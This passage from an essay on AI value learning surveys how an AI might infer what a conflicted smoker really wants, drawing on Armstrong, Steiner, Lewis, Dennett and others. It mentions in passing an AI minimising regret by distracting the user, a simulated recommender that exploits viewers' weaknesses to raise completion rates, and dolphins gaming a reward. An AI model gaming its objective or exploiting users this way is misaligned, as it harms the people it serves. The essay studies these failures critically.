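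Relying on regret alone would be dangerous even if people always expressed it truthfully. Armstrong warns that an AI might simply minimise regret. The smoker's assistant could do that by distracting her every morning before she had time to think about the previous night.

In a second post with the same main title, *Normative assumptions* (2017), Armstrong considers using everything people say about their values and giving the AI a database of known lies to help it discount the unreliable parts. But somebody has to label the lies. If the smoker says "I could stop whenever I like", and then "that was true", the AI has no more reason to believe the second statement than the first. If other people label her statements, their own biases will affect how the AI corrects for hers.

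Armstrong suggests that judgements of rationality are largely judgements about what shouldn't matter. Most people's tastes change between breakfast and lunch, and nobody calls it irrational to want cereal at one and curry at the other. He compares three ways of changing what a shopper will pay:

| What changes the price she offers | How Armstrong classes the change |
|---|---|
| She has just heard an irrelevant number | A bias |
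| The seller has insulted or complimented her in private | Somewhere in between |
| The seller has done so in front of an audience of millions | Perfectly rational |

The shopper might offer the same prices in all three cases. Armstrong thinks people judge the cases differently because of the stories they tell about themselves, in which pride and reputation count as real motives but a random number doesn't. The smoker's two observers disagree about whether the hour of the day can properly change what she wants, a question that also arises with the cereal and the curry.

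Armstrong therefore proposes that engineers decide which emotions and stories matter, train an AI to recognise them, and only then let it interpret what people say. He thinks this would be more stable than leaving an AI to invent its own categories, but he offers no test of this claim. He also accepts that people's stories about themselves are inconsistent, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

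Statements and actions also conflict. Gorman and Armstrong describe how Netflix first built its recommendations on the ratings that customers gave to DVDs, then found that what people watched was more useful for its business. But they also cite an experiment comparing clicks with ratings, which found that people sometimes clicked more because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made that trouble worse.

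*Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposes, for such cases, the normative assumption that inferences from speech and from action should mostly agree, and that an AI should have rules for what to do when they don't. With the smoker, the assistant would have to rely mostly on those rules. If it asks her to approve a plan to lock the cupboard, she'll approve it at breakfast and object at nine, so asking her leads back to the conflict it hoped to resolve.

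### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and their brains might show the difference. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat. He is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money.

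She may want the money, in which case she called because she looked at the cards and worked out that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she called because his confident manner convinced her that he had the better hand. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

Now suppose that Alice is a computer program. In one version, a function called "card estimate" calculates her chance of winning, and she calls if it is above a half. In the other, a function called "player estimate" calculates it from Bob's behaviour, and she calls if it is *below* a half. Anyone who read the code would know what she wanted, provided that the functions did what their names suggested, but the parts of a human brain are not labelled in this way.

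Instead of reading Alice's code, an observer could watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work with a human Alice, but only because people make many normative assumptions when they watch each other. A perverse Alice, who acts against her own goals, would fold her winning hands if she wanted the money.

Armstrong elsewhere distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. An engineer with *black-box* knowledge of a robot knows its policy. With *white-box* knowledge, she also has the program that produces this behaviour, but every name in it is replaced by a meaningless string. With *structured white-box* knowledge, she knows which parts of the program are beliefs, which are preferences, and which choose the actions.

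Many programs produce the same behaviour. A preference for simple ones is a good guide when moving from black-box to white-box knowledge, but it helps little in deciding which parts of a program to label as beliefs, preferences or the action selector. If beliefs and preferences both feed into the action selector, someone could swap their labels without changing the diagram of the program. They could also apply those two labels only to wires in the diagram and call everything else the action selector, which gives the degenerate decomposition with an indifferent planner.

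Even a complete wiring diagram of the smoker's brain would do little to settle her observers' disagreement about what she values. It might show one circuit that becomes active when she sees the packet and makes her reach for it, and another that becomes active in the morning and leads her to ask for the lock. Although both observers would predict the same activity in every neuron, one would label the first circuit "temptation" and the second "what she values", while the other would label them "what she enjoys" and "guilt".

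Armstrong responds by requiring more of anything labelled a "preference". For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in someone's values usually comes with a personal crisis. Each requirement rules out some absurd labellings. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, an AI could work out the rest from a few of them. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so tangled together that even a long list of examples wouldn't separate them. Requiring preferences to change slowly doesn't rule out labelling the smoker's craving a preference, because a craving for nicotine can last for decades.

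A critic could object that including preferences makes an explanation of behaviour simpler. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, for example, anyone who knows which goal each team is attacking can describe what happens next very briefly. Armstrong replies that the division that gives the shortest description needn't be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that humans find it easy to separate out preferences because they already have a theory of other minds. He thinks researchers should test whether he or the critic is right. It may also be that no part of the brain corresponds to preferences, and that they exist only in the descriptions people give of each other.

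Brain scans might supply some of the labels. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* points out that scans can partly show how a brain handles a particular idea or image, so a researcher could perhaps find the activity that goes with thinking about a cigarette. Finding the activity that goes with genuine regret is harder, because she would have to scan people whose regret she already counted as genuine, which requires some other test.

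### What language models absorb from text

Language models learn to predict text, and much of what people write explains why somebody did something. Novels, advice columns and court reports distinguish what people wanted from what went wrong. A model trained on them could supply thousands of assumptions that no engineer would think to write down.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* warned that this might not be enough. An AI could have all of Wikipedia and predict human behaviour perfectly, yet still conclude that people are fully rational. In the author's view, "It would not be wrong." The AI could still know a great deal about what people *call* irrational. For example, a language model can learn from people's writing that most writers would describe a broken resolution as a lapse. This is a fact about writers, so to conclude that the act is a lapse, the engineer has to assume that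 whatever most writers would call a lapse is one.

This is progress, because engineers who once needed an impossibly long list of assumptions might now need to state only a few, about whose judgements count and what to do when they conflict. Where nearly everyone agrees, as with anchoring, those choices make little difference. The smoker is a harder case because judgements about motives differ between cultures, and a model trained mostly on American text might well explain her behaviour in an American way. Text may also favour her morning self, much as Schelling's writing favoured the self that was awake, because few people write while they are giving in to a cigarette.

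Written explanations contain information that is hard to recover from actions. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, and one of the nine moral outlooks in the game Dungeons & Dragons, from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". The researchers then trained other programs to recognise a character's motivation and outlook from more than a million recorded steps.

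The programs identified a character's motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the best of them identified the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The motivation of a character who keeps collecting treasure is easy to recognise, but a character who helps a stranger might be kind, might expect a favour in return, or might be looking for allies. The researchers had also given the programs the right answer for thousands of characters, an advantage that the smoker's observers lack.

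The experiment measures what classifiers can recover from simulated characters, so it doesn't show how well a current language model would judge a real person. It does show that the training of the model playing the characters can affect the results. When a warden offered one "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported him to the authorities. Starace and Soule think this probably reflects the model's safety training. The classifiers had also partly learned how one model portrays a given outlook, so they did worse when a different model played the characters, even though an independent judge found the performances just as faithful.

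If the same happens when a language model judges the smoker, its judgment will combine the opinions of the people who wrote its training text with those of the company that trained it. Armstrong accepted in 2017 that everything engineers train an AI on is a human answer of some kind, but he thought some ways of collecting those answers were better than others. A language model may be a very good way. Its answer can also describe how people disagree about a case, unless its developers have trained it to give a single answer.

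### Knowing people's weaknesses without their values

Learning how people go wrong also makes it easier to take advantage of them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that the worst combination is an AI that knows people's irrationalities but not their values. Such an AI doesn't know what to offer someone in exchange for what it wants, so it can only exploit her weaknesses. If it knew only her values, it would have to trade with her by offering something she wants.

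They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000, and whose goal is to have the user watch to the end. Each video has five features that people may actually want, such as genre and storyline, and five tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has her own tastes and her own susceptibility to the tricks. If D is the distance between a video's features and her tastes, and T is the distance between its tricks and her susceptibilities, then:

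P(she watches to the end) = exp(−D² − T²)

What watching is worth to her = 10 − 100 × D²

A value of zero means the video is exactly as good as whatever else she would have done. Suppose one video has tricks that suit her perfectly and a D² of 0.2. She watches it to the end with probability 0.82 and is 10 worse off. Another has a D² of 0.05 and a T² of 0.5. She would be 5 better off with it, but she would finish it with a probability of only 0.58, so the system recommends the first.

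In a simulation of 150 users, a system with information about both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos on average, and left them about 2.4 worse off. A system that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them about 3 better off. Among the systems that pursued views with partial information, the one that started with only the users' tastes did the least harm, and the one that started with only their weaknesses at first exploited those weaknesses as much as it could.

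Both learned what they were missing from the users' behaviour and moved towards the same loss of 2.4. So in this model, starting with knowledge of people's values delays the harm but does not prevent it. The users benefited only when the system's goal was to serve them. All the users were simulated, and the formula treats tastes and tricks symmetrically, which real viewers may not.

The warning is most relevant to an AI that is still learning. Gorman and Armstrong expect engineers to try out normative assumptions, see what the AI does, and revise them. Until they finish, the AI will pursue something other than what people value. Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. That rules out the more successful method of Shah and colleagues, which learns a person's biases before her values. If the smoker's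 assistant had studied her missed trains in this way, it could know that she would find it hard to refuse a packet left on the table at nine without knowing whether she would be glad to find it there.

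## Finding preferences in people who are not agents

Every method so far assumes that the smoker has one true planner and one true reward function, and tries to find them. In *Reducing Goodhart* (five posts, first published in 2021 and later rewritten), Steiner denies that such a pair exists. A person is a physical system, and nothing in the physics marks out her values. Observers describe her with simplified models, some of which include wants. On this view, her preferences are parts of those models, so what she wants depends on both what she does and how an observer models her.

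Steiner's earlier post *Humans aren't agents* makes the case with a thermostat. The thermostat turns on the furnace whenever its sensor is colder than the dial setting, so it seems to want the whole house at that temperature. If someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and now it seems to want only the downstairs warm. Someone who knows how the thermostat works has no further fact to discover about which of these it really wanted. An observer could cover both cases by saying it wants to raise its output whenever one voltage is below another, but then the word "want" adds nothing to the physical description.

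Steiner thinks the same happens with people. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. But when offered Doritos, he eats those instead, so an observer has to use a less flattering model, in which he wants things that taste good. If somebody pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave like someone who wanted more heroin, and the observer would have to switch to a model based on anatomy and chemistry. Each new model covers more environments but relies less on wants, and Steiner sees no level of detail at which the true values appear.

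### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

Two surveyors who disagree about the height of a hill can settle it with a better instrument. They can also disagree about how many hills an island has, because one counts a long ridge as two hills and the other as one. A perfect map wouldn't settle that. They would have to decide what to count as a hill, and the best choice might depend on whether they were planning a road or writing a guidebook.

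Steiner thinks the smoker's two observers are like the surveyors counting hills. The last post of his series, *Goodhart*, suggests that even the exact state of someone's brain leaves room for different inferences about what they want, so several accounts of a person can be acceptable at once. An assistant could give each account a probability and update it as evidence came in if there were a fact about whether the smoker wants to quit. But if both accounts are acceptable descriptions of her, "60 per cent likely that she wants to quit" isn't the probability of anything.

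Armstrong had already argued that people's preferences are underdefined, and Steiner credits him with much of the approach. But as Steiner understands him, Armstrong still wants to end up with a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score, because an AI that maximises one has no reason to change what it maximises. Steiner is more interested in how an AI could learn the whole structure of the models that people use for one another.

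### Competent preferences

If there are no true values, an AI needs something else to learn. Steiner proposes the *competent preference*, and an observer could look for one like this:

1. Consider many models of the person and her surroundings, some large and some very small.
2. Keep the *agent-shaped* ones, which describe her in terms of beliefs, wants and choices.
3. Score each by how well it predicts for its size.
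4. Read off the preferences in the models that score well.
5. Accept that each preference holds only over some range of situations, and that they can conflict.

For the third step, Steiner suggests the following measure, taken over some period of time:

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

An observer with no idea whether the smoker will light up needs one bit to record each evening, as for a coin toss. A model that gives her an 80 per cent chance of smoking cuts this to an average of 0.72 bits, a saving of 0.28. A model that correctly predicts every morning request saves the whole bit. Suppose that each model takes 20 bits to write down (an invented figure):

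| Model | Bits saved per day | Competence over 10 days | Competence over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the evening she wants a cigarette | 0.28 | −17 | 8 |
| In the morning she wants the cupboard locked | 1 | −10 | 80 |

Over 100 days both preferences are competent, although they conflict. The morning preference scores ten times as high because she is more regular about it, but that doesn't mean it matters ten times as much to her. Steiner himself points out that someone can be vague about a value they hold dear and very consistent about something trivial. But he doubts that a preference can be very important to a person if it doesn't help predict anything they do.

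A person can sincerely report a preference that isn't competent. Steiner's example is preferring two bananas to one. If the preference is competent, a model that includes it predicts his choices at different times of day and in many situations. If his answer depends on the question's wording, or on which arguments about bananas he read first, the preference is incompetent.

One reader wondered whether this made it impossible to frustrate a competent preference. If an AI only ever gives Steiner one banana, wouldn't the most predictive theory be that he prefers two, except when the AI gives him one? Steiner answered that a preference has to help predict how he reacts to his life, which it can do even if he never gets what he wants. He might complain about the single banana every day for years, and the wish for two would explain the complaints.

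He compares preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is short and useful, but it isn't fundamental, and it fails when the gas is too dense. Similarly, "she wants a cigarette" can be a good model of how a smoker behaves during evenings at home but a poor model of how she behaves on her week-long walk in the hills.

A person's preferences can also belong to models that have few terms in common. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is using a model that divides his day into large pieces, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he is using a model of brief sensations, such as touching sandpaper or stretching his back. Neither model includes a way to weigh an evening's dancing against a spoonful of sugar. Yet he finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay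 at home and eat sugar continually.

An observer could try to get the exchange rate from one enormous model covering every moment of Steiner's life in detail. Steiner doesn't want anyone to model him that way, because at the finest level of detail the model implies that whatever he did was what he wanted. Comparing preferences across smaller models is, as he says, an open problem.

Sometimes the competent preferences nearly all point the same way. Trainers once rewarded their dolphins for each piece of litter they removed from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces. We predict the trainers' behaviour far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool than a pool full of scraps. Steiner calls this a *one-sided* competent preference. It explains why everyone agrees that the scheme went wrong, whereas the smoker has no such preference about her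 cupboard.

### What counts as agent-shaped

Competence alone doesn't rule out the degenerate decompositions, which fit a person's behaviour without explaining it. In the earlier invented example, the greedy decomposition, which rewards the person for whatever she does, had a complexity of 1,010 bits, and a sensible one had 1,200. Both reproduce her whole policy, so they predict equally well, and the greedy one is 190 bits more competent.

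The second step, which keeps only the agent-shaped models, therefore has to exclude it. This step easily removes the decomposition whose planner ignores the reward function, because nothing in that decomposition corresponds to a want. The greedy decomposition and the mirror image of a sensible account are harder to remove, because each contains rewards and a planner that responds to them. Excluding them requires the further assumptions that a want is more than a record of what the person did and that people tend to pursue what they want.

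Steiner adds his own requirement that the model should have something like human limitations. His hands could physically make the movements that would produce a cure for cancer, but he doesn't make them. A model that counted every physically possible movement as an option might imply that he prefers people to have cancer. He relies on common sense to decide which acts were really open to him.

None of these requirements makes a prediction more accurate, so each is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. Steiner openly calls the definition of "agent-shaped" partly magic, meaning a step that should be possible but that nobody knows how to carry out, and *Goodhart* lists finding such models of humans inside an AI's larger model of the world among the unsolved problems. Competent preferences therefore don't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. But they require less than a decomposition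 does, because a small model of the smoker's evenings can be good enough without decomposing her entire policy. When two models score nearly the same, as the two observers' accounts do, Steiner can keep both.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers of language had reached a similar problem by 1960. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit just as well, because whenever one is present so is the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine meant there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to discover.

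His student Donald Davidson extended the problem from words to beliefs. If a woman standing in sunshine says something we would translate as "it's raining", she may have a false belief or our translation may be wrong. The abstract of *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes that an interpreter, who can't know a speaker's beliefs in advance, must work out her beliefs and meanings together. Her words depend on both, much as the smoker's policy depends on both her planner and her reward function.

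Davidson limited the possible interpretations with a *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker consistent, and correspondence requires the interpreter to take her to be responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. A successful interpreter will therefore find the speaker's beliefs "largely true and largely like their own" (Lepore 1998, *Conceptual schemes*). Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation would remain, but he compared them to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are different numbers for the same facts. The two interpretations of the smoker are not equivalent in this way, because an observer would open the cupboard under one and lock it under the other.

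David Lewis, another American philosopher, stated the problem in a form much closer to value learning. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charges of his particles and how he would have moved in other circumstances, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in their desires. If the physical facts don't settle a question about what Karl believes, desires or means, he thinks the question has no definite answer.

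He lists six principles that an interpretation of Karl must more or less satisfy, and two of them deal with desires:

- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each act should be the one with the highest expected value by his own lights.
- *Charity*: Karl should desire what he ought to desire, which in practice means what we would have desired in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.

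The other four connect Karl's attitudes to his language.

Together, these two principles exclude the worst decompositions. Rationalization rules out the perverse smoker, who always chooses what she likes least. It allows the greedy decomposition, in which every act is perfectly rational, but charity rules that out, since nobody in her place would want to smoke on a Tuesday merely because she smokes on Tuesdays. Lewis thought that such principles came from common sense and helped to define the words "belief" and "desire", so somebody who ignored them would be talking about something other than desires.

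But charity requires interpreters to use their own values. Lewis anticipated this objection and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His reply is fair when people broadly agree, as they do about stepping out of the way of buses. An observer who has given up smoking and one who enjoys it, though, can both interpret the smoker as charitably as possible, and each will conclude that she wants what that observer would want.

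Lewis also allowed for people who satisfy the principles only roughly. If no interpretation fits perfectly, there can be several equally good compromises, and he gave as a possible example "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". The smoker looks like another, since one set of desires rationalizes what she does in the evening and a different set rationalizes what she does in the morning. But Lewis refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit *perfectly*. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that some of the principles were still missing. He could have read Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems as proof that behaviour and simplicity aren't the only constraints.

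Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) changed the question. He argued that we should look for the scheme that best interprets everyone of Karl's kind, and then apply it to Karl. He compared this to interpreting a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of the same model, a certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from having its usual effects, the state still means that the number is in the register, because of how the other calculators work.

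This means that other people's behaviour can help to determine what the smoker wants. If cravings count as temptations under the best scheme for human beings, then her craving is a temptation too, even if it would count as a desire under a scheme made for her alone. The result depends heavily on whether her kind is human beings, smokers or people addicted to nicotine. Lewis admitted that the choice of kind could be unclear and could leave a person's desires indeterminate. He offered two ways of talking about such a person. We can attribute only the desires on which the best schemes agree, or all the desires that any of them assigns. Both observers agree that she enjoys smoking and dislikes the next morning, so the first option lets us say that much, but it doesn't settle whether she wants the cupboard open or locked, while the second implies that she wants both.

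### The intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move in three ways. She can work out what the electricity will do, look up what its designers programmed it to do, or assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these the *physical*, *design* and *intentional* stances. *Some Thoughts on Dennett*, a set of lecture notes, describes the intentional stance as a procedure in which we attribute to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and then assume that it acts rationally on them.

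Predicting people from their beliefs and desires can save a lot of work. A commenter on *Humans aren't agents* pointed out that anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent, but only a player as good as Kasparov could predict his individual moves. Beliefs and desires are therefore useful to any observer with less computing power than the thing it observes. The commenter was responding to Steiner's suggestion that a model might instead have psychological parts that produce wants together, with no single part representing a want. A powerful AI could find such a model more accurate. It would then not need to model people as agents to predict them, and would do so only if someone told it to.

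Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that beliefs and desires are real in the sense that a pattern can be real, even if they are only a convenient way to predict behaviour. He starts with a picture of regular black and white bars and adds random specks. The bars are still there if "regular bars, with the following exceptions" is a shorter description than a list of every dot. With enough specks, the list of exceptions gets so long that this description is no longer shorter, and the pattern is gone. Steiner's measure of competence applies the same idea to wants.

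Dennett accepted that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same man and be equally successful overall, even if they made different predictions about some of his acts. One might see a simple pattern in his behaviour and treat a lot of it as noise, while the other saw a more complicated pattern with less noise. Dennett held that both patterns would be real, and that no deeper fact would show which observer had described the man's real beliefs.

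He thought that such ties were very unlikely in practice. That seems right for whole lives, because each observer has to explain thousands of ordinary acts, and the smoker's observers agree about nearly everything else she does. But a tie over one cupboard is enough to leave her assistant without an answer. This tie is also harder to break than the one Dennett described, because the two observers make identical predictions, so neither can ever predict better than the other.

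### Objections to the denial of true values

A reader of Steiner's first post objected that his five decisions show only that a good description of someone's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against a naive picture, in which people have a utility function and we can judge an AI by comparing its results with it. He wanted to know how to talk about an AI going wrong without assuming any such standard. The reader said that this makes the picture hard to use rather than false, which seems correct. Steiner's better argument is that even complete knowledge of a brain would leave the question open, though he puts it as a conditional and nobody has such knowledge.

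People talk as if there were preferences to find. The smoker might say that she is still working out whether she really wants to quit. According to a comment on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, which replies to a similar worry, talk of "learning about" one's values does imply a fact that one's beliefs are approaching. Whether there is such a fact, and whether one is approaching it, are separate questions. A program set up to search its surroundings for objects that aren't there would still keep revising its estimates of where they were.

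Another objection to Steiner's view is that someone who builds an AI wants something from it, so at least the builder must be an agent. It is also unclear what calling an AI's behaviour "bad" could mean if nobody really wants anything. Steiner replies, in the comments on *Humans aren't agents*, that people do want things in the ordinary sense that models containing wants are useful for describing them. He rejects only a further, essential kind of wanting that would single out one correct list of wants. "Bad" can mean bad according to how he currently models himself, although he uses several such models and all of them are vague. In an imaginary dialogue Steiner wrote to explain his view, one speaker claims that whatever people eventually program into the AI must be what they really wanted. The other, who speaks for Steiner, answers that this doesn't help anyone who is still deciding what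 to program.

The reader hoped to build up a person's values one environment at a time, and Steiner replied that preferences often conflict even within a single environment. The reader also argued that an AI will need some way of handling inconsistent preferences in any case, so dependence on the environment creates no special difficulty. This leaves little to disagree about. Steiner wants to get better at using models of preferences that aren't utility functions, while the reader wants to repair the utility functions one inconsistency at a time.

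A last group of critics prefer to say that a person contains several *subagents*, each with its own wants. One commenter finds in himself a preference for saving lives and a preference against killing, which usually agree but conflict in the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by killing one. He suggested that almost everything Steiner says about conflicting models could be restated in these terms. Steiner accepted the restatement but thought the likeness was shallow. People who speak of subagents usually mean a couple of dozen distinct characters who bargain with one another, while Steiner means something like 10,000 overlapping models, most of which don't bargain at all. For example, people don't settle the trolley problem by letting the two preferences take turns.

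The smoker is a better case for subagents than the trolley problem. Steiner counts hiding temptations from oneself as behaviour that fits the subagent description, and the smoker does this every morning. A model with a morning self and an evening self, each trying to outwit the other, predicts the lock, the key and the spare packet, so it is likely to be competent. It is still one model among others, and it doesn't determine which self the assistant works for.

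### Reasons, values and the role of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also gives up the search for a reward function, but for different reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another. If the smoker prefers an evening without a cigarette, the ranking doesn't show whether she minds the damage or the dependence, so we can't use it to predict whether she would welcome a harmless cigarette. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they need them. By values they mean concepts such as health, honesty or beauty, which describe a thing and judge it.

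They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. *Evaluate*: judge each option separately by each value that applies.
2. *Commensurate*: weigh the judgements against each other, as far as that is possible in the circumstances.
3. *Decide*: act on the ranking that results, which may have gaps.

Gaps in a person's preferences matter because a reward function can't represent them. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may have no preference without being indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one country wouldn't settle the matter. A reward function gives each option a number, so it must either rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

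With three stages, the smoker's observers can say more exactly where they disagree. The first thinks she weighs health above pleasure and then fails to act on that judgement at nine in the evening. The second thinks guilt distorts her weighing in the morning. A third possibility is that she has never managed to weigh health and pleasure against each other. She would then have no overall preference about smoking for either observer to discover, even though she cares a good deal about both her health and her cigarettes.

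A reward function that scores each moment separately also has trouble with promises. An evening cigarette may be worse for someone who resolved that morning not to smoke, but the reward can reflect this only if the description of the evening includes the resolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other formats that can represent desires that extend over time. A utility function over whole lives could too, but without further limits it would also allow the interpretation that a person wanted only to perform the exact sequence of acts she performed.

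They recommend separating values from mistakes by assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning every act afresh. They suggest that this assumption may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. It does make the perverse smoker implausible, since always choosing the worst option takes as much thought as always choosing the best. They acknowledge that part of its appeal is normative, because it lets us make sense of people as rational creatures while forgiving their errors. In effect it is a more forgiving version of Lewis's rationalization principle.

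Resource rationality gives more weight to decisions that a person has thought about for longer. It would favour the smoker's morning self if she thinks hard at breakfast and later smokes without thinking, but her evening self if she asks for the lock out of habit and argues carefully with herself before she smokes. An observer would have to find out which she does, and evidence could help to answer that question, unlike most of the earlier ones.

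Steiner's denial would probably still apply to a model built from reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge theories in psychology on which people's reasons don't usually cause their actions. They reply that reasons can still justify what people do, and that an AI should look for justified grounds for action. But two interpreters could justify the same act on different grounds, so the three-stage model is best seen as a more detailed model of people as agents.

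Their larger proposal is that an AI should meet the standards of its social role instead of matching anyone's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. People who can't agree on what the smoker wants might well agree that a good assistant doesn't put a sedative in her tea, and tells her in advance when it will refuse to unlock the cupboard.

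But a good assistant is helpful, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe judging helpfulness as estimating someone's goals and then asking whether an act served those goals. The role limits what the assistant may do to the smoker, but the assistant must still work out what would help her. An assistant that talks to a person every day will also change her preferences, according to more recent work on alignment. If it mentions her lungs every evening, she may come to weigh her health more heavily, and the standards for its role would have to specify whether that counts as helping her or interfering.

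## Using people's wishes about how they are interpreted

Even if both accounts of the smoker are reasonable models, her assistant still has to decide whether to unlock the cupboard. Steiner proposes letting her help choose the model. People have opinions about how others should interpret them, and she may wish that nobody would take her requests seriously at nine in the evening. Such a wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about how one's preferences are interpreted, ranked, combined or changed.

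Under Steiner's proposal, an AI would learn from people how they want to be modelled, which of their wants they endorse, and how it should settle conflicts between those wants. The way an AI settles conflicts can matter even when neither side is better. Steiner imagines an AI that breaks every tie between people's moral intuitions by picking the answer that leads to the most paperclips. Any single decision is hard to object to, since each was a tie, but most people wouldn't want an AI to decide that way.

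### Two smokers

Suppose a second woman also smokes on eight evenings in ten and asks someone every morning to lock the cupboard. The first woman disowns her evening choices, but the second disowns her morning guilt, which she blames on a family that treated every pleasure as a weakness.

Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives several possible meanings of "she wants to quit". The middle column of this table follows his examples, and the last column applies the same tests to the second woman.

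| Possible evidence | First smoker | Second smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Which pill she would take | One that stops her smoking | One that stops the guilt |
| How she talks and feels | As if the craving were a nuisance | As if the guilt were a nuisance |
| What she would change in the code of an AI that was learning her values | It no longer counts smoking as a real preference | It no longer counts the morning requests as real preferences |

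Steiner thinks these acts form only a loose pattern, with no essential feature in common. Someone can therefore talk about quitting every day and still refuse the pill. It is then unclear how far, if at all, she has the meta-preference.

With this evidence, the assistant would lock the first woman's cupboard and leave the second woman's open. The two observers already had the evidence, because a complete policy includes what each woman would do if someone offered her a pill. Steiner adds the rule that an AI should interpret a person partly according to her wishes about how she is interpreted. This is another normative assumption, though more modest than "whatever she decides at breakfast is not a mistake", because it allows different answers for the two women.

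### Learning in a loop

An AI needs some model of a person before it can learn how she wants it to model her. Steiner's proposal therefore works as a loop:

1. Start with a rough model of people, which the engineers choose.
2. Use it to infer what a person wants, including how she wants the AI to model her.
3. Revise the model to fit those wishes better.
4. Go back to the second step with the revised model.

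Suppose the engineers start by assuming that the first smoker wants whatever she does most often. The AI infers that she wants to smoke, but also that she dislikes it when friends take her evening behaviour at face value, so it gives her evening requests less weight. In the next round, it can treat her morning requests as serious plans and look for details in them, such as an exception for birthdays.

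The third step is the hardest to build. If she said "don't take me literally when I'm tired", the AI would have to turn this into new settings for its own learning procedure. *Goodhart* lists this among the unsolved problems. Engineers also can't leave the job to a separate component, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works.

### Where the loop can go wrong

Meta-preferences are preferences, so they need interpreting too. When the first smoker says she would take the pill, one observer interprets this as a considered wish to be free of a craving, while the other attributes it to the same guilt that makes her ask for the lock. An assistant could ask whether she endorses her wish to take the pill, but her answer would also need interpreting.

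In principle, people can have wishes about their wishes without end. A person can watch random videos, wish she didn't want to, and then have doubts about that wish. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, compares the problem to a driver flashing her headlights at another car. She does it because she expects the other driver to work out why and check his own lights. Both drivers reason about each other's reasoning, but they need only a few levels of it.

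Steiner hopes that an AI can similarly treat each higher level as a correction to the one below, with the corrections quickly getting smaller. If the first correction moves an estimate by 4 and each later one moves it half as much as the one before, all the corrections together move it by at most 8. An AI that stopped after three would have moved it by 7 and could be wrong by no more than 1.

Nothing guarantees that the corrections shrink, however, especially when meta-preferences conflict. A single smoker might disown her evenings at breakfast and her mornings at nine. Suppose an AI gives each self a share of the say, and each self asks for a larger one. The AI listens to each in proportion to the share it already has, so it multiplies each share by itself and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. With these invented rules, the morning self's share changes like this:

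| Round | If the morning self starts with 60% | If it starts with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The engineers' first guess therefore decides what happens to the cupboard. It would not decide the outcome if both selves agreed that mornings should count for three-quarters, because an AI that moved towards what they asked for would reach that weighting from any starting point. But the two selves of Schelling's smoker each try to defeat the other, so his case gives little reason to expect such agreement.

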